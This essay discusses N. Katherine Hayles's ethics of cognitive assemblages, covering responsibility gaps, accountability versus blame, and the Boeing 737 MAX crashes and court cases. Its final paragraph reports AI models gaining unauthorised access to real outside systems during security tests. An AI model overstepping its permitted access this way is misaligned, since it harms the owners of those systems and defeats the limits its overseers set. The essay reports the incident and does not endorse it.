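# N. Katherine Hayles on Ethics for Cognitive Assemblages: Responsibility Shared Between People and Machines

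## What the chapter asks and what a cognitive assemblage is

N. Katherine Hayles is an American literary theorist, also trained in science, who writes about how computers change the way people read, think and decide. She is a research professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a professor emerita at Duke University. Her book *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) won the René Wellek Prize for literary theory. She works in critical posthumanism, a line of thought in philosophy and cultural theory that questions the idea that humans are self-contained, fully in command of themselves and above animals and machines.

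Her chapter "Ethics for Cognitive Assemblages: Who's in Charge Here?" came out on 28 November 2022 in the second volume of the *Palgrave Handbook of Critical Posthumanism*, on pages 1195 to 1223. She had already spoken on the subject in Finland. The University of Helsinki's *Programme* (2019) for the conference "Moral Machines?" lists her opening keynote, "Cognitive Assemblages and Their Implications for Ethics", on 6 March 2019. Vivek Nallur of University College Dublin spoke at the same conference on machine ethics, the attempt to build systems that take moral considerations into account when choosing actions. Hayles thanks him in the chapter for help with its bibliography.

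The abstract starts from a mismatch. Most work in developed countries, writes Hayles (2022), in *Ethics for cognitive assemblages*, now goes on in working collectives of humans, nonhumans and computational media, and these are what she calls cognitive assemblages. Yet most ethical frameworks deal with individual humans and leave the machines out. She takes up four questions:

1. How should people account for responsibility when an algorithm is involved?
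2. Which harms are specific to cognitive assemblages, and how can people best reduce them?
3. Can designers make algorithms that evolve ethical norms and behaviour?
4. Might computational agents themselves deserve ethical consideration?

*Ethics for Cognitive Assemblages* cites philosophy (Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders on the morality of artificial agents), political geography (Louise Amoore's *Cloud Ethics*) and engineering papers on robots that choose between actions on ethical grounds. It also cites five news items about Boeing and its 737 MAX airliner, which crashed twice, and a good deal of science fiction, from Isaac Asimov to the film *Ex Machina*. The chapter is behind a paywall, so this account of Hayles's reasoning rests on the abstract, the list of works cited, and her other writings and interviews.

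### Cognition without consciousness

In all four questions, Hayles assumes that a computer can be a party to a decision, whereas most people would call it a tool for making one. She arrives at this assumption by redefining cognition, which she did mostly in *Unthought* (2017), a book about mental processes that consciousness cannot access. She defines cognition as "the process of interpreting information in contexts that connect it with meaning".

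The key word is "interpreting". In *Algorithm, Thought, and the Humanities*, a review of the book, Daniel Punday (2018) points to the passage where Hayles ties interpretation to choice. By choice she means "programmatic decisions among alternative courses of action", not free will. Her example is a tree that moves its leaves to catch more sun. The tree's genes fix this behaviour, but the behaviour still selects one course among several in response to a signal. A glacier, by contrast, cannot choose between a shady valley and a sunny plain. In *Can Computers Create Meanings?*, Hayles (2019) takes from biology a useful test for whether a process involves choice, which is whether it can go wrong. A bacterium, for example, may swim towards what should be food and reach a toxin. Where there were never at least two options, she says, there is a plain causal chain and nothing to interpret.

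The remaining term, "meaning", applies to computers as well as living things, though it may sound like something only a mind could have. In Hayles and Sampson (2018), *Unthought Meets the Assemblage Brain*, a published dialogue with the media theorist Tony Sampson, she borrows the philosopher John Dewey's idea that the meaning of an action lies in its consequences. For a living thing, the consequence that ultimately matters is survival, while for a computer it is whatever purpose the designers gave the machine.

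Hayles leaves consciousness out of this account for two reasons, one of which comes from neuroscience. In Zournazi and Hayles (2022), *Creativity and Nonconscious Cognition*, a conversation with the philosopher and film-maker Mary Zournazi, she says that nonconscious processing in the brain starts 100 to 200 milliseconds after a stimulus arrives, while consciousness needs about 500. She also mentions experiments with densely coded images in which people recognised patterns that they could not put into words. They were sorting information correctly without being aware of it. If this counts as cognition in a person, then cognition does not require awareness.

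Her other reason is that dropping consciousness makes people and machines comparable. In *Nonconscious Cognitions*, the first chapter of *Unthought*, she reserves the word "thinking" for activities such as abstract reasoning, language and mathematics. She argues that computers resemble the nonconscious processing beneath such thinking much more than the thinking itself. Computers and nonconscious processing both handle information faster than consciousness can, find patterns, draw inferences, and spare consciousness data it could not absorb. She says their functions are similar but their mechanisms are not, and she rejects the theory that brains work by manipulating symbols as computers do. She also agrees with Sampson that computers simulate emotions without feeling them.

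Bacteria qualify as cognitive fairly easily. Hayles quotes the researchers Pamela Lyon and Jonathan Opie, who report mounting evidence that bacteria combine information from several sensory channels, make decisions under uncertainty, signal to one another (sometimes deceptively) and coordinate their behaviour. Bacteria have no brain, but they face alternatives in a context where something is at stake for them.

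Computers are the harder case. Hayles starts from the "if/else" command, which tells a program to do one thing if certain conditions hold and another if they don't. A program that branches this way selects among actions based on its data or sensor readings, and does so to achieve a result. Hayles accepts that the hardware itself has no options. An AND gate, one of a processor's elementary circuits, outputs a 1 when both inputs are 1 and a 0 otherwise. She locates interpretation at a higher level, in running programs, which receive unpredictable inputs, take their own outputs as new inputs, and use random-looking values that programmers deliberately add. A determinist could object that this makes the result hard to foresee but no less fixed. That is true, but it is also true of the tree, and Hayles's standard requires nothing that the tree can't do.

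The philosopher John Searle raised a different objection in 1980. He imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word, and concluded that a computer is in the same position. Hayles (2019), in *Literary Texts as Cognitive Assemblages*, thinks the example is loaded because it reduces a sophisticated cognizer to the level of his rule book. She prefers to speak of a spectrum, with simple programs near the bottom and networked systems with sensors much higher. But she concedes part of Searle's point when she discusses "Taroko Gorge", a poem generator by Nick Montfort that slots words into lines at random. She says the program understands nothing of what the words mean, though it "knows", in her usage, which grammatical category goes where, how the randomiser picks a word, and how fast the text should scroll.

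Terrence Deacon, a theorist of how signs arose in living things, denies that computers are cognitive. He says they are conduits through which programmers express their intentions. Hayles calls this "biologism" because Deacon takes autonomy, a condition that holds for organisms, and applies it to machines that develop through partnership with people. She adds that the cognitive work computers now do would arguably take the full-time labour of all 7.4 billion people then alive. This second argument counts against Deacon's remark that a finished computation produces nothing beyond rearranged matter and energy, but it doesn't show that computers interpret anything. A power station also does more work than any crowd of people could, and nobody thinks it interprets anything. The branching program supports her case better than the size of the output does.

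### From cognizers to assemblages

Anything that performs cognition in this sense is a cognizer. Cognizers include humans, all other living things and many technical systems, but not material processes or inanimate objects, according to a passage from *Unthought* that Amoore quotes in *Thinking with Algorithms*, an introduction to Hayles's work. This distinction replaces the older one between humans and everything else.

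Hayles takes the term "assemblage" from the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari and the sociologist Bruno Latour, and uses it for a shifting collection of people, devices, energy flows and materials. An assemblage is cognitive when information passes through cognizers who interpret it and act on it, so that each one's decisions affect the others. In *Cognitive Assemblages*, an article that preceded the book, Hayles (2016) describes cognition as both what the parts have in common and how they connect.

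City traffic control is one of the standard examples from *Unthought*. In the Emerj interview *How Unconsciousness and Technology Shape Our Chaotic Worlds*, Hayles explains the idea of a cognitive assemblage through the Los Angeles system, Automated Traffic Surveillance and Control (ATSAC). The blog post *jam hack* (mammoth, 2010) quotes a description of the equipment. More than 50,000 loops of insulated wire lie under the road surface, and a vehicle passing over one changes its magnetic field. There are also more than 700 video cameras overhead. The loops trigger software in switching boxes linked to the traffic signals. They also send data to control centres, where engineers monitor traffic flow and adjust the signal timings remotely.

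Sorted by function, it comes out like this:

| Function | In the Los Angeles system |
|---|---|
| Sensing | Wire loops and cameras |
| Interpreting | Software in the switching boxes, engineers in the control centres, drivers reading the lights |
| Acting | Signals that change, drivers who brake or pull away |

The wire loop alone is not a cognizer. It is closer to the glacier, since its field only changes when a car passes. The software is a cognizer in Hayles's sense, because its response to the pulse depends on conditions and could have been different. The engineer and the driver are cognizers too. The driver also affects what the software does next, since stopping at a red light produces a new reading in the loop. There may be no single answer to who held up the cars on a given street at ten past five, because the software changed the light, an engineer had altered the timing that afternoon,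 and several hundred drivers had picked the same route. This is distributed agency, in which the power to bring about an outcome belongs to several parts of a system together and to none alone.

Hayles told her interviewer that "assemblage" describes all this better than "network" because an assemblage combines loose boundaries with precise channels. Drivers join the system when they turn onto the street and leave it when they park, and it keeps running without them. But the sensors, the actuators and the cognitive processes of those involved determine who can affect whom, and how, so the system is not an "amorphous blob", as she puts it in *Nonconscious Cognitions*.

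In the 2018 dialogue, Sampson wants assemblages to include things without cognition, such as a storm that changes direction because human technology has warmed the sea. Hayles also includes material forces in her assemblages, but she says that cognizers direct and use them. Her narrower version has an advantage for ethics because it picks out the points in the system where something could have been decided differently, and there are no such points in a storm.

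### Why the individual is no longer the unit of decision

Hayles rejects the view that some person decides in the end, which one could hold while accepting the whole description. She told Zournazi that it no longer makes sense to treat the individual as "the relevant decision-making unit", and added that this is hard to get across in the United States, with its attachment to individualism and free will.

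Hayles first argues that computational systems gather, analyse and filter information before anyone sees it. People still have input, but it often builds on selections that machines have already made, so the result is a collaboration whether or not anyone thinks of it as one. The Los Angeles engineer looks at a pattern that software and cameras have put together for her, rather than at the streets. A minister who relies on a civil servant's memo is in a similar position, but can at least ask for the file. If Hayles is right, much of the data analysis is now too vast, fast and complex for people to do at all.

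*Unthought* has a chapter on high-frequency trading, in which algorithms buy and sell financial instruments within milliseconds. Hayles argues that this speed opens a "temporal gap" between human and technical cognition, in which machines can act on their own. She says conscious awareness takes half a second. An algorithm that needs one millisecond per decision can make five hundred decisions in that time, so no trader can approve each one. People can still write the rules beforehand or switch the algorithm off afterwards.

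Her last argument is about whole societies. In *Literary Texts as Cognitive Assemblages* she proposes what she calls a disturbing thought experiment, in which all computational media are destroyed tomorrow. Cars, trucks, trains, aircraft and supply lines would stop at once. The electrical grid and water purification plants would begin to fail immediately or soon after. Telephones, radio, television and the web would stop working, and the markets would crash. In 2019 she wrote that perhaps the majority of people now alive would die. By the time of her conversation with Zournazi, she thought that very few would survive. She gives no calculation for either estimate, though her argument hardly depends on one. She calls the relation between people and computational media a symbiosis, like that of two species that both gain from living together and are both in trouble if one of them fails.

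Most people do not notice how far this has gone. Hayles gives the example of a busy airport, where controllers, pilots and computers quickly exchange a great deal of information to land an aircraft, while the passengers see only a landing strip and perhaps hear an announcement.

However, dependence alone does not show that machines share in decisions. People also depend on rain to survive, and rain does not make decisions. The thought experiment shows how much is at stake, but the case for computers as participants in decisions also needs the earlier definition of cognition, which requires choice and interpretation. Anyone who sides with Deacon on that definition can accept every detail of the catastrophe and still hold that only people decide.

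Hayles thinks humans bear a special responsibility for the welfare of others and of the planet, and she does not treat people and machines as equals. In "Three Species Challenges", her chapter in *The Ethos of Digital Environments* (2021, edited by Susanna Lindberg and Hanna-Riikka Roine), she writes that humans have this responsibility because they stand out among species for their ability to predict the future and plan for it.

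## Who is responsible when people and machines decide together

If a self-driving car injures someone, the software, the designer, the owner or the manufacturer might be responsible. Hayles listed these possibilities in an interview on the podcast The Good Robot and said she could not begin to untangle all the complexities. Many philosophers would rule out the software because they think only humans can be responsible.

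### Knowledge, control and the responsibility gap

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people are morally responsible when their voluntary actions have morally significant outcomes that make praise or blame appropriate. Its example is someone who sees a person drowning and either jumps in or does nothing. Philosophers still use Aristotle's two conditions for blame. The person must have acted freely, with control over what they did, and must have known what they were doing. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks that control, and a nurse who gives the wrong drug because somebody swapped the labels lacks that knowledge.

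Those who hold that only humans can be responsible say that a computer never meets these conditions, because it understands nothing about what it does. They can also argue that understanding what it means to hurt someone requires knowing what pain is like. A program that feels nothing may rank "avoid harm" first without caring about it. On their view, such a program cannot act for moral reasons, so it makes no sense to blame it.

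Responsibility for harm done with an ordinary tool is easy to assign, because the act can be traced to the person using it. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn, by contrast, create a responsibility gap, in which an autonomous system causes harm and no person seems fairly to blame. People hold a manufacturer or operator responsible for a machine because they expect those parties to predict and control it. A learning machine changes its behaviour in use, so its makers cannot predict what it will do and its operators cannot control it in detail. No human involved then has the knowledge and control that responsibility requires, and neither does the machine. Matthias thought that society could either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or live with the gap.

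One can reply that the makers at least know they can't predict the machine, and release it anyway. They then bear some of the blame, just as a drunk driver with little control over the car is to blame for having chosen to drink. But this is blame for taking a risk, and the makers deserve little of it if the risk was reasonable.

The humans-only position also assumes that people come to their tools with their intentions already formed. Bruno Latour, one of the thinkers from whom Hayles takes the word "assemblage", rejected this assumption, and his best-known example is a gun. He disagreed with both sides of the American debate, the one that says guns kill people and the one that says people kill people. Someone who is angry and wants to hurt an enemy picks up a gun, and now wants to kill. That aim came from the combination of person and gun, and did not exist before.

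The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek made a similar argument about ultrasound scans in pregnancy. The scan shows the fetus as separate from the mother's body and lets doctors measure features such as the thickness of a fold at the neck, which indicates the risk of Down's syndrome. The fetus becomes a possible patient, and the parents may have to decide about its life. Even declining the scan is now a decision. The scanner did much to determine the parents' options, though nobody at its manufacturer told them what to choose.

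This is technical mediation, the view that tools help shape what people perceive, choose and do, so that moral action belongs to person and tool together. It explains the parents' situation much better than the idea that tools are neutral instruments. It is less useful for assigning blame, because a court can try only the person, not the person and gun together, and knowing how the intention arose does not excuse the shooting. Verbeek directs his practical advice to designers, who he thinks should anticipate how their products will influence the people who use them.

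### Accountability without blame

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders wanted to say that machines can do moral good and evil without saying that machines deserve praise or blame. Their paper *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) begins with levels of abstraction. A level of abstraction is a choice of which features of a thing to observe and what values each feature can take. In the paper's example, three people discuss an unnamed object. Anne, a collector, mentions its anti-theft device and single owner. Ben, who tinkers with machines, mentions its replacement engine and new paint, while Carole, an economist, mentions its fuel consumption and market value. They are probably all describing the same car, and none of them is mistaken. Floridi and Sanders argue that people likewise can't determine whether something is an agent until they have said which features they are observing.

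They give three criteria for an agent. It is interactive, meaning it and its environment can act on each other. It is autonomous, meaning it can change its own state without an outside stimulus. And it is adaptable, meaning its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it learns from experience.

Their example is Menace, a machine that the computer scientist Donald Michie built from matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. Each of some 300 boxes stands for a position on the board and contains coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random from the right box and plays that move. After a defeat the operator removes the beads that Menace played. After a draw the operator duplicates them, and after a win quadruplicates them. With enough games, Menace stops losing. Whether it counts as an agent depends on how much one can see:

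| What the observer sees | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | An agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One game | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A long run of games | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The games and the inside of the boxes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

In the last case, what looked like learning turns out to be a fixed procedure for moving beads about.

On their account, an agent is a moral agent if it can perform actions that cause moral good or evil. They imagine two entities, H and W, looking after hospital patients. Both take in information, revise their procedures and could have acted otherwise. H kills a patient and W cures another. One is a human and the other is a program. Given only this description, an observer cannot tell which is which, and so has no reason to call only one of them a moral agent.

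Floridi and Sanders agree that blaming a program is ridiculous, but they distinguish accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable if it is the source of a morally relevant act. Being responsible means being a fit target of praise or blame, which also requires mental states such as intention. Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother after trying to avoid both, was accountable but not responsible. The same is true of a search-and-rescue dog that saves a life while playing what it sees as a game. Accountability still calls for a response. People can monitor and modify a harmful program, disconnect it from the network, or delete it without a backup, much as antivirus software repairs, quarantines or deletes an infected file.

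They even express the moral standard for software mathematically. Let *f* be a function of the features one observes, and *t* a tolerance fixed in advance. The agent is good as long as *f* never exceeds *t*. For an email filter, *f* might be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. People still have to use ethical judgement to choose *t*.

As with the matchboxes, the same product can be an agent for customers, who cannot see the code, and a mechanism for the company, which can. Floridi and Sanders accept this and think that the customer's level suits most commercial software. But a company should not be able to turn its product into a moral agent by keeping the code secret. If anything, we should expect more of the company because it can see the code. This is less straightforward with neural networks, because designers can have access to every part of a network and still not know what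 it will do next. In her introduction to Hayles's work, Amoore notes that training one to recognise images can involve many millions of parameters, more than a designer can meaningfully observe.

### Discarded alternatives and the protester

Amoore (2020), in *Cloud Ethics*, doubts that reading an algorithm's code would settle who is responsible, even if people could understand it. She argues that algorithms learn through their relations with people and their data, so what they do exceeds what their source code contains. She calls them "ethicopolitical entities", which already have ethical and political force before anyone writes guidelines for them, and she does not believe that programmers can encode ethics into them. Holding an algorithm accountable, in her sense, requires people to examine the social and technical conditions in which it arose and works.

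They would find, among other things, discarded alternatives. For example, a face-matching program might give one person a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, but show the officer using it only the first person's name, without the probability. Hayles says in her conversation with Zournazi that Amoore wants to break open this apparent certainty so that people can doubt the result and consider other outcomes. Amoore adds that human decisions are partial and opaque too, so putting a person back in charge would not be enough.

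Hayles also retells an example in which Amoore imagines joining a street protest in Britain, where surveillance cameras are everywhere, and one of them records her face. The image enters a database that the police later use to arrest somebody. Hayles says most people would call the protester's connection to the arrest negligible. The protester neither knew about the later use nor controlled it, so on Aristotle's conditions she is clearly not to blame. But the same is true of everyone else whose face is in the database, and the database would be useless without their faces.

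In Hayles's account, Amoore argues that correlation is replacing causality. A system can link people to an event without anyone being able to say how they contributed to it. This plainly worries Hayles, who doubts that any scientist would accept the argument of Chris Anderson, an editor of *Wired*, that large databases make causal explanation unnecessary. She concludes that ethics cannot rely on correlation alone and has to find some way of "determining and attributing responsibility".

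### Where Hayles places responsibility

In an interview on The Good Robot podcast, Hayles herself tries to determine who is responsible by distinguishing responsibility from accountability. She imagines a dog whose owners have illegally trained it to fight other dogs. The dog is accountable for the serious harm it can do, but it is not responsible, because its owners trained it to fight. The right response is to isolate the dog until somebody can retrain it. With malware, the right response is to isolate it and then dismantle it. A military drone that delivers a fatal strike is also accountable but not responsible. Hayles says responsibility lies with the people who designed the system and set the parameters within which the agent acts.

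Hayles uses Floridi and Sanders's distinction to trace responsibility back to the designers, which is not quite what the two had in mind. They doubt that one can always find a human who answers for a piece of software, because teams build it with automated tools and bought-in components, and maintenance keeps changing it for years. They count it as an advantage that their view ends the regress of looking for the responsible individual.

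Her examples make that search look easier than it is. People who train a dog to fight want it to fight, and people who program an armed drone intend it to strike. Matthias's problem concerns systems that do what nobody wanted or foresaw, like a family pet, raised with care, that one day bites a visitor. The drone may not be an agent at all by Floridi and Sanders's criteria. Hayles says it is not responsible, because it operates as its programmers set it to. By those criteria, a machine that only follows its program is not adaptable, at least for those who can see the program.

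Hayles's position may also be inconsistent. She holds that the individual is no longer the relevant unit of decision. If a strike results from a cognitive assemblage as a whole, it is unclear why the designers should answer for it.

The best way to reconcile these claims is to separate how an outcome came about from who has to answer for it. The sensors, software, analysts and operators produced the strike together, so an investigator has to examine all of them to explain it. The people who have to answer for it are those who had the power to arrange the assemblage differently. The designers had that power as a group, so they are responsible as a group, and the investigator doesn't have to attribute each result to a single designer.

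Hayles does not state this explicitly, but passages from *Unthought* that Amoore quotes support it. In them, Hayles shifts attention from the individual to "the consequences of the actions the assemblage as a whole performs". She describes an "asymmetric distribution of ethical responsibility", in which the human bears a responsibility that the technical system does not. She also recommends looking for "inflection points", places within a system where intervention can change what it does. In the podcast, she says that free will and individualism work poorly as concepts where agency is distributed, though they are not "altogether irrelevant".

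This reading also narrows the responsibility gap. Designers may be unable to foresee a particular harm, but they can still answer for leaving out a sensor, accepting a certain error rate, or releasing a system that nobody could interrupt. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, concludes that the designer keeps strong moral responsibility even in the extreme case of an agent that rewrites its own program.

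"Designers" is too narrow a word here, because an engineer may have had less say over a drone than the officials who ordered it, and no say over the mission. Hayles's phrase about setting the parameters can and should be read to include those officials.

### Blame, firms and the word "agent"

Critics of this approach fear that it helps companies. The more parties share in an outcome, the easier it is for a firm to say that the outcome was not its doing.

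Giving a machine some responsibility doesn't reduce the firm's share. Part of this worry comes from treating responsibility as a fixed quantity. The dog's trainer is no less guilty because the dog did the biting, and Floridi and Sanders give the machine only accountability, which doesn't include blame. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied high-frequency trading, found that humans, not algorithms, face prosecution for "spoofing", which means placing orders that a trader intends to cancel, in order to mislead others.

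The practical danger is harder to dismiss, because a firm can withdraw a faulty model, announce that it has fixed the algorithm, and perhaps satisfy the public before anyone asks who approved the release. Floridi and Sanders do not rule this out, since they welcome people becoming less inclined to assign responsibility at any cost. Hayles's version guards against it only if people also ask who set up the system.

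Rainer Mühlhoff, a philosopher and mathematician at Osnabrück University, thinks the problem begins with the vocabulary. In *The Ethics of AI* (2025), he shares much with Hayles. He too describes AI systems as assemblages, and he thinks that an ethics built around the individual moral agent has reached a dead end. His main case is the predictive models that platforms train on the behaviour of millions of users. No single user's data matter much, and one user leaving does not prevent the model from being built, but it could not exist without the users collectively.

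Mühlhoff therefore turns to collective responsibility, an idea from the political theorist Iris Marion Young. In her example, landlords, estate agents, tenants and buyers all follow accepted rules and together shut poorer people out of housing. Young was less interested in dividing up the blame than in what the participants should now do together. For him, that means political action, above all for strong regulation of the data industry. Amoore's protester would likewise not be to blame for the arrest, but she could join others in contesting how the police use the database.

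Mühlhoff contrasts this with the "distributed responsibility" of a 2016 article by Floridi, which Hayles put on her reading list for the podcast. He reads the article as adding up small individual contributions, and objects that a crowd is more than their sum. The objection is only partly fair, because Floridi's article by default assigns full responsibility to every agent that helped cause the outcome, whatever the agent intended. But the article does start from causal contributions, and Mühlhoff denies that one can break a crowd's behaviour down into those.

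In the book's conclusion, *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, he refuses to describe AI systems as autonomous agents, or even as potential moral agents or moral patients (beings whose interests count morally). These terms suggest that machines have joined society as creatures alongside people, whereas he sees AI as a technology that structures how people relate to one another. He asks which powerful interests benefit from the belief in machine agency. In his view, the actors that need to be aligned with human values are those that build and deploy AI, mostly corporations, and the way to align them is regulation. He presents the assemblage view as an ethical stance, which he prefers because it opens a critical viewpoint, not because it is truer.

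Hayles could reply that if the assemblage is only a stance, a company that prefers a different stance has little to answer for. Mühlhoff remarks that treating AI as human-like is metaphysically wrong, so he too relies on some facts about what machines are. On Hayles's account, software selects among alternatives, and anyone who wants to know whose interests a system serves has to find out where it selects and on what basis. A firm can also avoid that inquiry by calling its product a neutral tool, a description that Latour and Verbeek attacked. Hayles also does not invite people to treat machines as persons. On The Good Robot, she warns listeners against projecting consciousness onto anything that shows cognitive ability, and says that the purpose of AI should be to foster human values.

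Mühlhoff still has a point about how people understand the word. When a bank says that its system decided to refuse a loan, few customers will take this to mean that the system selected an option and cannot be blamed. Brey (2014) suggests using "moral factor" instead for any component of a network that has moral implications. The drone, the ultrasound scanner and the police database are all moral factors, and the term does not imply that they can be blamed.

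The substitute loses a distinction that Floridi and Sanders built into "agent". The scanner and a learning system are both moral factors, but only the learning system can change its own rules after release. Whoever releases it has to keep checking how it behaves in use, because it may no longer behave as it did in testing.

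## The harms of shared decisions and how to govern them

Boeing's 737 MAX is an unusually well-documented case of people and software causing a disaster together. Two of these airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Hayles cites a 2019 CNN report about Boeing's reliance on a single sensor that people had flagged to the regulator 216 times.

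Official investigators later saw far more evidence than the reporters had. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. The staff were Democrats and judged the regulator harshly, but much of their evidence consists of Boeing's own emails and minutes.

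### What Boeing and its regulator knew

The 737 dates from 1967. For the MAX, Boeing fitted larger engines in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in certain flight conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the aircraft's nose seemed too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots. It relied on measurements of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors for this, but MCAS used only one at a time.

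MCAS would count as a cognizer by Hayles's definition, though a very simple one. It selected between moving the stabiliser and leaving it alone, and a false reading could make it select the wrong option.

Boeing had a financial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. Under a 2011 contract, it would owe Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required such training. Southwest had firm orders for 200 aircraft and options on 191 more. In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might have "a greater certification and training impact".

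By then Boeing had evidence of the danger. In a simulator test in November 2012, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018.

The FAA might have learned of it through its authorised representatives, Boeing employees whom the FAA allows to check on its behalf that a design meets its rules. At least four of them knew about the ten-second test, and the Committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. FAA rules did not always require them to pass on what they knew. One representative asked colleagues in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who answered said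 they perceived "undue pressure".

In March 2016, Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, and another senior manager approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Hours later Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not find out about the redesign until after the first crash. The Committee could not establish whether anyone at Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

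Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis for the stronger version of MCAS. After a test flight that June, an engineer asked whether the system's ability to activate repeatedly was a safety issue. A colleague thought it wasn't, but he noted that a pilot fighting the system could over time end up with the aircraft badly out of trim, which is close to what happened on both fatal flights.

Teal later told the Committee's staff that he had not known about the single sensor, the repeated activation or the ten-second test when he approved the redesign. He had relied on the programme's engineers but did not supervise them. "[N]one of them worked for me but all of them worked for me," he said.

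The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. That August, Boeing reported to its supplier that a warning light meant to alert pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet. Boeing planned to fix the fault in 2020. It drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. The manual that Lion Air received a year later still described the warning as if it worked.

### The two crashes

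On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain logged several warnings but did not mention the switches.

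The next day a new crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots struggled against it. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea after 13 minutes, killing 189 people.

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. A false reading had again triggered MCAS. By this time many more people could have acted. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, Boeing had told all operators about MCAS four months earlier, but the MAX was still flying. The FAA grounded it three days after the second crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

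Investigators disagreed about what caused the crashes. The Indonesian report on the first one listed nine contributing factors, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). The Ethiopian report on the second gave a single probable cause, repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a false sensor reading, as quoted in Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*. The NTSB objected that a bird had probably knocked the vane off the sensor and that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that French investigators also thought the Ethiopians had neglected the crew's part.

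National interest may have influenced the findings, since the Ethiopian state owns the airline and Boeing is American. But the findings are compatible, because a better-prepared crew might have saved the aircraft and a second sensor might have prevented the emergency. Chesley Sullenberger, the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told the Committee that designers should not set traps and then count on pilots to escape them. He seems right about responsibility, because Boeing had years to reconsider its design, far longer than the six minutes the Ethiopian crew had.

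### The courts

The US Department of Justice charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees deliberately misled the FAA about MCAS. The charge did not cover the deaths. Boeing admitted responsibility for the acts in the charge, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case while the company met certain conditions. FlightGlobal puts the cost at $243.6 million in penalties, $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' beneficiaries.

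Forkner was the only individual to stand trial. Prosecutors said he had misled the FAA about how much training pilots would need. His lawyers called him a scapegoat (Koenig, 2022, *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA*). On 23 March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him on all four counts of wire fraud. One juror quoted in *Flying* saw the affair more as a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication".

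The case against the company lasted longer. The timeline in the US Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* shows that prosecutors declared Boeing in breach of the agreement in May 2024 because it had not set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal. In May 2025 the two sides signed a non-prosecution agreement, which requires Boeing to pay another $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million to the victims' beneficiaries and $455 million towards better compliance.

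O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. He wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability" and criticised the lack of an independent monitor, but held that he had no authority to refuse. Families of the victims appealed. The Fifth Circuit ruled in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights and that it had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. Curley (2026) reports in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* that the court declined to rehear the case in May 2026. Prosecutors can still revive the charge if Boeing breaches the new agreement.

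Forkner's acquittal shows that a fraud trial is poorly suited to a failure of this kind. The prosecution had to prove what one man intended, so evidence that many others had also failed to pass on information could only help him. The acquittal does not mean nobody was to blame. Boeing had both the knowledge and the control that blame requires, but largely in different people. Teal could have stopped the redesign but did not know the risks, while the authorised representatives knew some of the risks but did not have the final say on the design.

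This differs from the responsibility gap that Matthias described. MCAS did not learn, and it behaved as its programmers had specified. People at Boeing could have foreseen the danger, and some did. The gap arose from how the company had divided its work, which was also somebody's decision. And it is reasonable to expect a chief engineer who signs off a flight-control system to ask how many sensors it uses.

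Punishing the company avoids having to prove one person's intention, but a fine alone does not change who tells whom about a dangerous test result. O'Connor's criticism matters because an independent monitor might have checked that. Ricaurte Quijano (2025), in *Algorithmic assemblages of power*, also analyses harm across whole assemblages, and argues that powerful actors should face legal accountability because they can cause more harm. In Boeing's case, this would apply to the senior managers and the FAA's leadership well before a technical pilot or a crew.

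In a more recent case, software also misjudged the situation. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Several models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected.

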